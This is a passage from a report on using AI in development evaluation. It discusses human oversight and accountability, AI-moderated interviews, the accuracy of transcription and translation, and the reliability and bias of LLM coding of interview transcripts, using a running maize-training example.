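| Analyst in the capital | How similar schemes turned out elsewhere | She has read only what the LLM has read |

A contract that requires only "a human" is therefore too vague. The team needs someone who has the context the task requires, can speak freely about it, and sees the AI's output before it is final. For the coding of the hill interviews, that might be the interviewer and two farmers from a village that has no further business with the trainer. Farmers will sometimes disagree with one another, and the team can report that disagreement as a finding instead of treating it as an error.

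### What a reviewer must achieve

Premise 4 also has an unstated condition. Reviewers improve an evaluation only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose an LLM codes 1,000 passages and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 50 of these errors but also changes 27 (3%) of the 900 correct codes to wrong ones, so the evaluation ends up with 23 fewer errors.

Now suppose a newer model gets only 40 wrong and the reviewer works exactly as before. She removes 20 errors and adds about 29, so her review makes the coding worse. At these rates, she adds more errors than she removes whenever the LLM makes fewer than about 57 errors in 1,000 passages. This example uses invented numbers and weights all errors equally. If the errors she catches would have changed the conclusion and those she adds are trivial, her review is still worthwhile. But a team can't assume that a review which helped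 with last year's model will help with this year's. It needs to measure how often the reviewer corrects errors and how often she introduces them, as well as the LLM's error rate.

The reviewer's skill matters as much as her time. Glandon points out that AI can help poorly resourced teams do more, but that these may be the teams without the expertise or safeguards to catch its mistakes. He says the ability to notice when an AI text subtly distorts the evidence is hard to develop and "easy to overestimate". If he is right, premise 4 is likely to fail in some of the places where AI would save the most work.

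None of this implies equal human effort at each stage. The UK Evaluation Society's principle, as Kuhn-Patrick gives it, combines human control with "proportionate use", with safeguards that match the risk. Some evaluators would go further and redistribute the effort. For example, in *AI Is Revolutionizing Everything. Where Can (Human) Evaluators Add the Most Value?*, Sagmeister (2026) would let AI take over much of the data collection and assign more people to analysis.

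### The separate argument from accountability

Many evaluators would want a person in charge even if an LLM made no mistakes. If a donor closes the training because of an evaluation, the farmers and the ministry can reasonably ask someone to answer for the finding. That person should be able to explain what the finding is based on, respond to a challenge, correct the report if the challenge succeeds, and accept the consequences if the work was careless. According to The 4th Wheel, AI can support decisions but "cannot be accountable" for them.

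The consultancy does not argue for that claim, but one reason for it is that an LLM's explanation of its coding, which it can produce on request, may be plausible text rather than a true account of how it arrived at the code. The model also faces no consequences if it is wrong. Kuhn-Patrick once asked an AI tool for programmes comparable to one he was assessing. The list was convincing, but he noticed before submitting his report that one of the programmes had nothing to do with his subject. He writes that if he had missed the error, an apology from the AI would not have helped him in front of the commissioner.

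CEB's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the board of UN agency heads, lists human oversight and accountability as separate principles, and UNEG (2025) has approved five principles specifically for evaluation. Separating oversight from accountability makes sense because the two arguments lead to different arrangements. Under the argument from context, people should be involved wherever they would correct errors. Under the argument from accountability, someone must be answerable for every finding, but people need not be involved at every stage. One team leader could answer for the whole evaluation if she had a good enough way of knowing how each part was done.

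Writers on responsibility have long debated whether anyone can have such means. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about its behaviour and has enough control over it. The operator or manufacturer of an older machine usually met this condition, but a machine that learns can behave in ways neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible in the traditional sense for some of their actions.

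His gap is narrower in evaluation than in self-driving cars, for example, because a car acts before anyone can inspect its decision, while a draft chapter has no effect until someone accepts it. An evaluator who could not have predicted an LLM's sentence can still read it, compare it with the transcripts and delete it. If she publishes a false sentence that she had the time and the sources to check, she is responsible for it in the ordinary way.

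The same gap appears when there is too much material to check. Nobody will reread the 31,800 daily situation reports from Western Sahara to confirm how software sorted them. A person can still answer for the method by having people code a random sample, comparing it with the software's results and publishing the error rate. Statisticians similarly answer for an estimate without vouching for every survey reply. The World Bank's evaluation office says it discloses the model it used, how it validated the output and how accurate the results were. Sampling and disclosure are a reasonable way to answer for a pattern across thousands of reports. But a published error rate would not satisfy a charity that lost its grant because the software misread its proposal, so decisions about individual cases need someone who has looked at the case.

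### Whether a signature is enough

The simplest way to make someone accountable for a report is to have her sign it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish showed what can go wrong in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator nearest to a failure takes the blame even though she had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

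One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed the valve had closed because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the early blame fell on them.

An evaluator who signs off AI work can be in a similar position. Reading the 320,000 words of the maize interviews once, at 250 words a minute, takes more than 21 hours. If her contract allows one eight-hour day for checking, she can read about 15 of the 40 transcripts and must trust the LLM's analysis of the rest. She may see only a table of themes, which shows what the LLM produced but not what it left out. If the findings turn out to be wrong, the agency can truthfully say that a human evaluator approved them, probably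 without mentioning who set the one-day limit.

Seniority does not solve the problem either. In its AI strategy, the World Bank office acknowledges that the analysts who do the work know much more about it than the managers who check it, and concludes that "the hierarchy can't be omniscient". It gives a community of analysts, data scientists and evaluators a role in governing AI, alongside a review board. Undeclared use of AI widens the gap, because a team leader can't check AI's work if she doesn't know AI was used.

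A signature still helps by giving the farmers and the ministry a named person to hold accountable, and the prospect of blame may lead the evaluator to insist on more time or ask how the LLM produced its themes. But the prospect of blame has this effect only if she can refuse to sign without losing her fee. It is fair to hold her accountable only if she knows where AI was used, has the sources and enough time to test its output, and has the authority to reject it. If the commissioner denies her any of these, the commissioner should share the responsibility.

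Someone also has to be reachable after publication. CGIAR's *Considerations and Practical Applications for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Evaluations*, guidance from an international agricultural research partnership, includes assigned responsibility and a means of redress under accountability. For the hill farmers, redress would mean being able to have a wrong finding reopened. Sagmeister notes that outside evaluators normally leave once they have delivered the final report, so the person named on the cover may no longer be paid to respond. At IFAD, the evaluation office's own staff are responsible for the quality and contents of evaluation reports, even when consultants have done part of the work, so a complainant can at least write to that office.

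## Data collection: interviews, translation and field presence

Data collection determines what evidence a team has to analyse. The team chooses whom to talk to, follows up only some remarks and writes down only part of what it sees. If someone challenges a finding after publication, the team can recode the transcripts or rerun its calculations, as long as it has kept its material. But anything the interviewer did not ask, notice or record is normally lost, because the team can't go back to the original interview.

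AI now does some of the asking, and much of the work of turning speech and handwriting into text.

### How an AI-moderated interview works

In an AI-moderated interview, an LLM asks the questions and chooses what to follow up on. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes a free platform for such interviews. The researcher first writes instructions for the LLM, with an outline of the topics, an opening question and advice from sociology: ask open questions, ask about particular events, never suggest an answer. The instructions also contain codes that the LLM must output when the interview is over or the conversation becomes legally or ethically problematic.

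Suppose a maize farmer types, "I stopped going in May." The program adds this to the transcript and sends the whole transcript to the LLM with the instructions. The LLM generates the next question, perhaps "What happened in May?" This repeats until the LLM outputs one of the codes, which makes the program show a closing message. To code the interviews, the program gives a new LLM session one transcript at a time with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the farmer gives the state of the road as a reason for leaving. The LLM returns a one or a zero and a sentence of justification.

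Other systems leave the LLM less freedom. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) fixed the main questions in advance and let the LLM generate only the follow-ups, so that every respondent covered the same topics.

Many voice interviews use speech recognition to transcribe answers for the LLM and a synthetic voice to read out its replies. If the software transcribes an answer wrongly, the LLM may ask about something the respondent never said instead of asking the right follow-up question. Some newer models process speech directly. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) describes one such system, which lets the interviewer and respondent interrupt each other. Its designers added a visual signal after people in the pilot were unsure whether the system could hear them.

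### Comparisons with human interviewers

*Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI* (Chopra and Haaland, 2023) started much of this work. In the study, an AI interviewed 381 people about why they did not own shares. Many of them seemed to believe that investing means picking good stocks, which takes expertise. A separate large survey confirmed that shareholders and others differ in this belief, and Geiecke and Jaravel report that the interviews also predicted choices that respondents made eight months later. The answers therefore contained real information, but the main study, which Chopra and Haaland registered as a descriptive survey, had no human interviewers for comparison, so it can't show whether a person would have learned more.

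Geiecke and Jaravel compared AI interviewers with human ones. Four doctoral students or recent graduates interviewed people face to face and by text chat, and an AI interviewed people by text and by voice. Eight sociology students then graded the transcripts without being told which kind of interview each came from. They used a scale on which 1 meant comparable to the worst human expert, 3 to an average one and 5 to the best.

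| Interviewer and medium | Grade by the standard of a text-chat interview | Grade by the standard of a face-to-face interview |
|---|---|---|
| Person, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Person, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each figure averages 15 to 17 grades, with a standard error of about 0.3, so chance could easily explain the small gap between the AI's voice interviews and the face-to-face ones. The gap between human interviewers who talked and those who typed is much clearer by the face-to-face standard. Typing apparently hampers human interviewers, so a comparison that makes them type favours the AI.

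The grades also leave out part of an interviewer's work. The graders read only the words, so an interviewer who noticed someone look at the door before answering got no credit for it unless she mentioned it aloud.

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned students to a human or an AI interviewer, both using the same chat window. They call this the first direct comparison, but that overlooks the grades in the table. The students talked about times when they had needed help with their studies. The human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and the AI was a small model running on the researchers' own server. On the first day, the AI repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long irrelevant passages. The researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews, which left 20 with the AI and 21 with people.

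The median interview took about 28 minutes with a human interviewer and 29 with the AI. The AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers, and collected 65% more text, largely because it took three seconds to produce a question while they took 39. Answers were equally relevant. They were slightly less specific with the AI, scoring 3.6 compared with 3.8 on a five-point scale, but the sample is too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points. Five students, all interviewed by the AI, skipped a total of 22 questions. They may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or may have grown tired of its follow-ups.

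Counting text can also mislead when the interviews being compared had different purposes. *MimiTalk* (2025) found 121 AI interviews richer in information than 1,271 human ones, but the human ones came from a collection of broadcast interviews. In its smaller test with ten researchers, the human interviewers were better at capturing cultural context and emotional nuance.

### AI interviews in poorer communities

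Aid evaluators often need to interview people who read little, share a phone or distrust unknown callers. These people are harder to interview by chat than students or members of online survey panels.

The impact measurement firm 60 Decibels had an AI conduct phone interviews in Peru in November 2024. *Telephone Surveys Meet Conversational AI* (Lang and Eskenazi, 2025) reports that 131 of 2,539 direct calls (about 5%) led to a complete interview. Most of the people on the call list were university students. The firm's own staff judged that the AI handled rating questions about as well as human interviewers usually do, but probed less deeply. Human interviewers did not phone a comparable group, so the low completion rate may have little to do with AI.

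A study in rural India had more encouraging results. In *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, Maurya (2026) asked 315 women with little education the same ten questions, beginning with their age and ending with contraception and who decides about another child. When a local volunteer read the questions from paper, the women answered 46% on average. They answered 74% when a plain synthetic voice asked the questions by phone, and 89% when the voice used local forms of address, spoke more slowly, reminded them that they could skip questions and murmured acknowledgements.

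These differences may not all come from the technology. Maurya did not randomise, and each volunteer handled one method with 15 women, so three volunteers handled the whole 89% group. Maurya also counted answers without checking whether they were true. A woman might be franker with a machine than with a volunteer from the area, or might give it any answer just to finish.

People supplied much of the context in this study before the interviews began. Community health workers told the volunteers how women of different ages expect a stranger to address them, chose the voice closest to the local dialect, and listened to sample questions. A volunteer also assisted each woman. Without such an introduction, people may refuse automated calls. Before LLM interviewers existed, Avdeenko, Gaertner and colleagues (2023), in *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?*, compared recorded robocalls with human callers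 among 12,017 people in rural Pakistan. The consent rate was 92% lower for the robocalls, partly because people mistrusted automated calls.

*Evaluating a large language model-powered system for semi-structured interview in health research* covers a similar problem in a rich country. Currie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an AI interviewer with fewer than thirty caregivers of children with asthma, all in subsidised housing in Washington. The caregivers found it easy to use and non-judgmental, but it adapted poorly to context. During each session, one researcher gave technical help and another watched for signs of discomfort.

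*Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya*, a set of slides by Koca, describes a trial designed to answer the question directly. Koca plans to randomise 800 people to a phone interview about vaccines with either a human or an AI, check their answers for honesty and ask whether the call felt private. MIRERC (2025), the research ethics committee of Meru University, approved the study in December 2025, and the slides contain no results. The lead investigator works for Human Truths, and the slides also advertise AI interviews at less than a tenth of the usual cost. The plan to have reviewers at Harvard read the transcripts without knowing whether a human or an AI conducted the interview is therefore an important safeguard.

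### From speech to English text

Even when a person conducts the interview, software often produces the text that others read. *Enhancing Living Standards Surveys in LMICs using Large Language Models* (Wollburg, 2026) describes how the World Bank's household survey programme is building such a system. Interviews take place in noisy surroundings, and speech recognition is unreliable in languages with little digital material. Wollburg warns that recognition errors may be systematic, that translation can shift meaning and emphasis, and that errors can compound.

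A systematic error is worse for an evaluation than a random one. If the software handles a hill dialect badly, hill farmers will appear to say less than farmers on the plain, or to speak more vaguely. The team could mistake the effect of these errors for a real difference between the districts.

Errors compound because each step relies on the output of the one before. Suppose the hill farmers speak Swahili and one says "nilikopesha mbolea", which means "I lent fertiliser". The software misses a syllable and writes "nilikopa mbolea", "I borrowed fertiliser", which is then accurately translated into English. If this happens in several interviews, the team may conclude that farmers couldn't afford fertiliser and recommend a credit scheme, when in fact they had fertiliser to spare and weren't using it. A reviewer has to listen to the recording to find the error, because the English matches the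 Swahili transcript.

Engineers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of words that the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If the fertiliser mistake were the only error in a 1,000-word interview, the rate would be 0.1%, which looks excellent. A rate measured in English or French is also a poor guide to accuracy in Hausa or with a regional accent. Wollburg gives no rates by language and asks when a transcript is good enough for analysis. That depends on what the team wants to learn from it. To judge whether its transcripts are good enough, a team can have a bilingual listener check a random sample from each district against the recordings and count separately the errors that change the meaning.

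### The 2026 pilot

The consultancy Social Impact tested AI transcription and translation tools with the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency. Nelson, Glucroft and Pucilowski (2026) presented the results in *From Pilot to Practice* at Glocal Evaluation Week in June. They rated three transcription tools on completeness, accuracy, words the tool had added and how it handled people talking over each other. Two tools scored 8.3 out of 10 and the other 7.6. The two translation tools scored 9.5 and 9.4. These are ratings, so 9.5 does not mean that 95% of the sentences were right.

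The lower-scoring translation tool struggled with accents and made more inferences. The presenters describe AI as "helping" conversations to make sense, but this can hide places where the original conversation did not make sense. A farmer who breaks off mid-sentence when talking about the chairman may be conveying something by stopping, and a tool that completes the sentence removes that evidence. Glossaries of project terms helped little. Recording quality mattered a great deal, as did whether the language was a common one.

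The presenters nevertheless report savings of more than $30,000 on an evaluation in Niger. They are extending the method for French and testing other languages. They call human review essential but do not say whether they subtracted its cost from the savings.

AI did worse at de-identification, the removal of details that could reveal who was speaking. The team tried ChatGPT in several set-ups, with many prompts and examples. Its performance was inconsistent, and it sometimes marked whole paragraphs instead of the identifying details. The team went back to de-identifying by hand.

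That decision was sensible because most names and other direct identifiers were already gone from the transcripts, so the remaining clues were probably indirect. "The widow who keeps the seed register" contains no name, but everyone in the village knows who she is. If the software misses the phrase, she remains identifiable, and if it deletes the paragraph, the team may lose her account of how the register works. Recognising the clue takes local knowledge, which a human reader from outside the area may also lack.

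The pilot also covered coding. The quality of the coding varied with the model, the list of themes and the instructions. It improved when the team supplied more context about the project. The presenters found no single best configuration. They want an audit trail of what the AI did, which they say ordinary chatbots don't provide.

### Handwritten records

AI can also let a team use evidence it would otherwise have done without. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) describes an evaluation that could draw on hundreds of thousands of school records, all handwritten and not in English. Typing them up would take many months, and evaluators would traditionally have given up on such a source. 3ie proposes combining character recognition with an LLM, which can use the rest of the page to interpret unclear handwriting. For example, if a column holds grades from 1 to 10, an unclear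 entry is unlikely to be 70.

People would first read some documents of each type and produce correct versions, which the team could then compare with the AI's readings. 3ie says the method would make it possible to build a record of each pupil's performance over several years, but reports no error rates for it.

The choice of reference documents matters as much as their number. A reference set should include every school and period that the evaluation will compare. If the AI often reads one clerk's 7 as a 1, the grades at that clerk's school will appear to fall, and an evaluator might blame the programme. A few hundred entries can be enough to estimate the overall error rate. If people check 400 randomly chosen entries and find 20 errors, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 7%. Estimating each school's error rate that precisely would require about 400 entries from each school.

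In other projects, 3ie's staff check 10–15% of the data that AI extracts from documents. They also found that a strange output may be correct. When an AI sorted photographs of fishponds, it labelled some ponds "black" and found no ponds in other pictures. Human reviewers saw that the photographs had been taken in the dark, so the AI's descriptions were accurate but the photographs were useless as evidence about ponds.

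### More voices or a closer look

The case for AI interviews is strongest when an evaluation could otherwise reach very few people. A team that can only afford 40 interviews has to leave out most villages. If an AI can phone 1,000 farmers in their own language, the team may discover that people in one valley all left the training in May, and can ask why.

A large set of interviews is not necessarily representative. At the completion rate in Peru, 1,000 interviews would take nearly 20,000 calls, and the results would cover only the one person in twenty who stayed on the line. Farmers without a phone or a signal would be left out.

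Remote interviews have some drawbacks that are unrelated to AI. In *The Effect of Survey Mode on Data Quality*, Markhof, Wollburg and colleagues compared phone and in-person interviews in rural Nigeria on 20 measures of matters such as health, work and food security, and found that people consistently answered differently by phone. Baseler, Chen and Ginn (2026) found few such differences in Uganda. Their experiment, reported in *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, also sent some people an interviewer they had met before and others a stranger. People were more likely to give the stranger answers that sound respectable. This did not noticeably change the estimated effect of an earlier programme, so rapport may matter more for learning what people believe than for measuring what a programme changed.

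An AI could perhaps become familiar to people over repeated calls, and may make some of them less worried about being judged. But neither an AI nor a human caller can see who else is listening, such as the official in the earlier example. Either can ask whether the farmer is alone, but the official may hear the question.

A visit also produces evidence that nobody planned to collect. On the way to an interview, an evaluator may see dusty, unopened sacks at the fertiliser dealer's, or a neighbour may walk with her and explain why he was never invited to the training. Evaluators rarely record which findings began with such encounters, so it is hard to measure how much they add. The encounters also depend on luck and on the evaluator's route, and an evaluator who sees only the villages near the road may get a false picture.

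AI calls can show where something odd has happened, and people can then go there if visits are still funded. In ALNAP's *AI is revolutionising everything. Why do evaluations still look the same?*, Sagmeister recommends AI interviews for breadth but makes an exception for affected populations, where he thinks trust, consent and power call for human researchers, preferably from the country itself. The Indian results suggest that this exception may be too broad for short questions on embarrassing subjects, but it seems right for the hill interviews about the trainer and the seed list, where farmers need to judge, before they speak, what will happen to their answers.

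### Consent, surveillance and reuse

Other people may also want to use interview records. Lesedi Senamele Matlala, a public policy researcher at the University of Johannesburg, interviewed South African evaluators in government, charities, universities and consultancies about digital tools, and described the findings in an article on allAfrica. Several said they had collected data for a government department, and that the department or another agency later reused it without the participants' explicit knowledge. Consent had often been reduced to a single click. The evaluators also worried that officials could use such data to monitor individuals, communities or frontline staff.

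The article does not report how many evaluators took part, so it can't show how common these practices are. Matlala says South Africa's general data protection law does not address the particular problems of automated, cloud-based evaluation, and that evaluators rely instead on habit and their software's default settings.

AI makes it easier to reuse interview transcripts for purposes the interviewees never agreed to. Suppose farmers consent to interviews only for an evaluation of their training, and the ministry later wants to know which of them sold their subsidised seed. An official would once have had to read forty transcripts to find out, but can now search them with an LLM in minutes. Having a person rather than a chatbot read the farmers the consent form would not have protected them any better from this reuse.

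People are still better than software at some parts of obtaining consent, such as noticing that a woman says yes because her husband has nodded. One possible advantage of software is that it has no daily quota of interviews to fill. The system in Peru introduced itself as a virtual researcher, and a fixed rule ended the call after any form of "no". Gallup warns that in some countries, including the United States, an AI interviewer may not be legally able to obtain consent, so a human has to start the call or obtain consent beforehand.

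MCC now asks anyone who proposes an AI pilot how they will store and encrypt the data and who will have access. Running the model on the team's own computers, as Guven and colleagues did, keeps the interviews away from an AI company, but the commissioner can still ask for them. To prevent this, the team needs a contract, signed before the first interview, that gives the ministry the findings but not the transcripts and sets a date for deleting the recordings. The date should leave enough time for someone to challenge the report, because once the recording is deleted, nobody can check whether the farmer borrowed fertiliser or lent it.

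## Analysis: coding and classifying the evidence

After collecting the interviews, the team has to turn them into findings. Much of this work is coding, which means labelling passages with themes. Sorting whole documents into categories, such as grant proposals that do or don't involve a government partner, is the same task applied to longer texts.

In deductive coding, a team writes the list of themes before reading the transcripts, usually from the evaluation questions and the theory of change, and applies it unchanged. In inductive coding, the coders develop the themes as they read. Suppose a hill farmer says, "In May the road was under water, and afterwards nobody told us the training had started again." If the fixed list contains "cost of fertiliser", "trainer's language" and "travel", a coder will choose "travel" and leave the second half of the sentence uncoded. A coder who is developing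 themes might write down "nobody told us", find similar remarks in other interviews, and develop a theme about farmers who felt that the programme had forgotten them.

An LLM is much easier to test when it uses a fixed list of categories, because a second coder can check each label against the list's definitions. Two good analysts who develop their own themes may produce different lists without either being wrong. Many projects use both methods. *AI in Action*, from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, describes a project that first develops a set of categories, then has an LLM sort more than 1,000 project documents into them and compares the results with human codes.

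### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose a team has 1,000 research papers and wants to find the ones relevant to its evaluation. An LLM decides which to include, and experts then read all 1,000 to check its decisions.

| | LLM included it | LLM left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant paper | 100 | 33 |
| Irrelevant paper | 67 | 800 |

Four scores summarise the table:

- Recall = relevant papers included ÷ all relevant papers = 100 ÷ 133 = 0.75
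- Precision = relevant papers included ÷ all papers included = 100 ÷ 167 = 0.60
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.67
- Accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all decisions = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.90

F1 combines recall and precision into one score that stays close to the lower of the two. An LLM that included every paper would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.13. The ordinary average of those is 0.57, but F1 is 0.23.

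Accuracy is the highest of the scores here but the least informative. An LLM that rejected all 1,000 papers would find no relevant ones, yet its accuracy would be 0.87 because it would be right about the 867 irrelevant ones. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2026) warn in *LLM4SCREENLIT* that the standard scores can mislead when relevant papers are rare and one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. F1 also has this weakness, because it treats missing a relevant study and spending half an hour reading an irrelevant one as equally bad.

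The table also shows that checking only the papers the LLM included can improve precision but not recall. A human reviewer who reads all 167 can remove the 67 irrelevant ones and raise precision to 1. Recall stays at 0.75 because the 33 missing studies are among the rejected papers. To estimate how many relevant studies the LLM missed, she has to read some of the papers it rejected. About four in every hundred would be relevant.

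### The World Bank and IFAD experiments

The example uses the scores from a real test. In May 2025, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) and IFAD's evaluation office published *Balancing Innovation and Rigor*, a guidance note that reports four experiments using LLMs to classify texts, summarise them, synthesise several texts, and extract specified information. The recall of 0.75 and precision of 0.60 come directly from IEG, which obtained them when searching literature for an evaluation. The other scores below come from a secondary account of the note.

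| Experiment | Scores |
|---|---|
| Classification | Accuracy 0.90, recall 0.75, precision 0.60 |
| Summary | Relevance 4.87 out of 5, faithfulness 0.90 |
| Synthesis | Relevance 4.20 out of 5 |
| Extraction | Relevance 3.25 out of 5 |

Summaries and syntheses have no single correct version, so the evaluators judged them on relevance (whether the AI selected the most important content) and faithfulness (whether the text agrees with its source). If the 0.90 figure is the share of statements that the source supports, a summary of ten statements would contain one unsupported statement on average.

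The low score for extraction is surprising, since copying out a fact sounds easier than summarising a report. It may be because a summary can leave out whatever the model handles badly, whereas an extraction has to supply the particular item requested. The scores fit the note's abstract, in which the Independent Evaluation Group reports that it was satisfied with classification but that completeness and relevance remained a problem in extraction and synthesis.

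The group considers a recall of 0.75 good enough for a first search of the literature, which seems right when people will supplement the search in other ways. It wants higher scores when more depends on the answer, such as when an LLM helps judge how far a set of projects has met its targets. Even in a first search, missing a quarter of the studies is harmless only if they resemble those the LLM found. If most of the 33 missed studies are in French, the review will underrepresent French-speaking Africa, and no one will be able to tell from the recall or precision scores.

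The group also advises using separate sets of documents to develop a prompt and to test it. If a team rewrites its prompt until the LLM codes the same 100 papers correctly, it has fitted the prompt to those papers, and the LLM's score on them will overstate how well it codes the rest.

### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Coding errors, like transcription errors, distort a comparison most when they are concentrated in one group. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, looked for this pattern in transcripts of open-ended interviews in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh. The interviewees were Rohingya refugees and, according to the peer-reviewed version, their Bengali hosts. The researchers used ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 to code the transcripts and compared the results with careful human coding. They found that the LLMs'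 errors varied with the characteristics of the person speaking.

Suppose that 40% of farmers on the plain and 16% in the hills are satisfied with the maize training. An LLM that flips one code in ten at random in both districts will report 42% and 23%. The gap shrinks from 24 points to 19, but the team can still see that satisfaction was lower in the hills. If satisfaction had been equal in both districts, these random errors would not have created a difference.

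Suppose the LLM codes the interviews from the plain correctly but mistakes a polite expression of thanks used in the hills for satisfaction. It reports 40% satisfaction in both districts, so the gap disappears and the donor may fund a second round in the hills on the same terms. Interviewing ten times as many farmers would make the team more confident of the wrong answer. A different pattern of errors could make satisfaction appear higher in the hills than on the plain.

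Ashwin and colleagues concluded that a team might as well train a simpler classifier of its own instead of using an LLM. The team needs good human codes to check whether an LLM is biased, and it can use the same codes to train the classifier. In the researchers' tests, such classifiers made fewer errors and were less biased than the LLMs.

The paper appeared in *Sociological Methods & Research* only in August 2026, but its first version dates from September 2023 and the models are from the same period, so the comparison may well come out differently today. An LLM also needs no training examples, so a team might need far fewer human codes to check it than to train a classifier. But the first step of the argument doesn't depend on the model, because a newer LLM's errors can be fewer and still be concentrated in one group, and only comparing its codes with people's codes for each group would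 reveal this.

A replication of the study would use current models to code the same interviews, then compare the error rates for refugees and hosts. Most recent studies measure how often LLMs agree with people overall. The closest recent evidence on how errors vary by speaker comes from *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), in which a version of Llama coded interviews with survivors of gun violence in the United States. The human coders understood African American English, but the automated system gave too much weight to colloquialisms. If only some of the people in an evaluation speak that way, misreadings of this kind will be concentrated in their interviews.

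### Recent models on a fixed list of themes

The broadest recent test is *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026). It had 46 LLMs code 150 transcripts for refugees' needs, using a fixed list that included food, medical treatment, physical safety and education, and compared the results with a reference version by human coders.

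The researchers used synthetic transcripts because they thought it wrong to reuse real interviews, which refugees had agreed to for planning aid and not for testing AI. They specified each speaker's main need, any competing needs and speaking style, then had the LLM Claude Opus 4.6 write the refugee's answer to a question about needs that aid in the camp had not met. They deliberately included many answers that were indirect or mostly off topic. The human coders found the transcripts realistic and sometimes hard to categorise.

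Several LLMs were about as reliable as experienced human coders, especially with a structured prompt and with "reasoning" switched on, which makes the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Models differed in how well they recognised needs that speakers only hinted at, needs that were not on the list, and concerns about safety and discrimination. The researchers therefore recommend focusing human checks on the themes where a wrong code would do most harm.

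Kobo, the organisation behind the study, makes data collection software with AI coding built in, so it has an interest in good results. Kobo kept the human coders away from writing prompts and published the scores of all 46 models, including the poor ones. Independent reviewers have not yet assessed the study. The study's literature review reports no published research on LLM coding in displacement settings, although Ashwin and colleagues had worked with transcripts from Cox's Bazar three years earlier.

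The synthetic transcripts limit what the test can establish. The researchers chose each speaker's main need in advance and had it written into the answer, so the text always contained some trace of it. The test therefore measures whether a model uses the information in a transcript, but not how often real transcripts lack that information, for example because nobody noted that an official was in the room. Text written by another LLM may also be easier for an LLM to interpret than a translated conversation with interruptions.

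Reports of agreement between LLMs and people need some care too. Marston and colleagues cite Jennings and colleagues (2025), who had GPT-4o apply a human list of themes to transcripts from medical education. It agreed with people 96% of the time, but the average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.71. The formula is:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

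If a theme applies to 7% of passages, two coders who apply the label at random at that rate will agree on about 87% of passages, mostly because neither applies it. Agreement of 96% then gives a kappa of about 0.69, which is good but much less impressive than 96% sounds.

Small changes in the set-up can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Evaluating LLMs for Credible and Rigorous Social Science Research*, Overton had four models classify tweets by their stance on Amazon's search for a new headquarters site. When he replaced a commonly used prompt with a more detailed one, one model's accuracy rose from 55% to 73%, while another's stayed at about 70%. The second model gave the same answer in about 96% of repeated runs. An LLM that codes a team's transcripts twice with nearly identical results may therefore still be wrong on about a third of them.

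Developers have also tried having several LLMs code the same text and discuss their disagreements, as human coders do. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), the method worked better with a concise list of themes, so an evaluator who adds a dozen finely graded themes may make the coding worse. Accuracy was higher when the AI coders disagreed more strongly. The method worked less well on subtle material such as interview transcripts.

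### When the model develops the themes

LLMs have been less reliable at producing their own themes. When Jennings and colleagues asked GPT-4 to do so, 31% of its themes matched those of the human coders, 26% were reasonable alternatives and 42% were not reasonable. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and today's models may do better. The percentages also depend on what the judges considered reasonable.

An automated system can also produce more codes than anyone could review. In the study of gun violence, the system first produced about 3,000 different codes on average, and a second step that grouped similar codes brought the number below 100. Minor changes to the prompt and data processing considerably changed the quality of the codes, so a team could get a different set of themes without making any substantive decision.

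An LLM's label can also lose part of what a participant said. In a study of robots and vulnerable people, a participant worried about "sexism, racism, and ableism", the last meaning prejudice against disabled people. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) reports that the human coder labelled this "Concern over ableism and other biases", while the LLM labelled it "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". The paper rates the LLM's label a high risk for marginalising the speaker because it drops ableism and adds "discrimination", a word the participant had not used.

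The human label also loses detail, because it reduces sexism and racism to "other biases". The coder apparently chose ableism because she knew which prejudice mattered most to the study. A team could give the LLM the same information. But if the team doesn't, and later counts how many people mentioned disability, this participant will be missing from the total, and nobody working only from the labels will notice.

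### Coding in working projects

Research teams choose tasks that they can score. In a working evaluation, the categories are often vaguer and the deadline is closer.

The largest of the recent projects covered 167 interviews, about 1.3 million words, on diabetes care at 12 American health centres. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026) describe using GPT-4o to apply 19 codes to the interviews. When they gave the model a whole interview and the definition of a code, its answers were vague and missed relevant passages. They switched to retrieving excerpts by similarity of meaning, but a search for the definition of "team-based care" might not return a passage about staff teaching patients together, which a researcher would file under that code. They therefore broke the 19 codes into 177 narrower questions.

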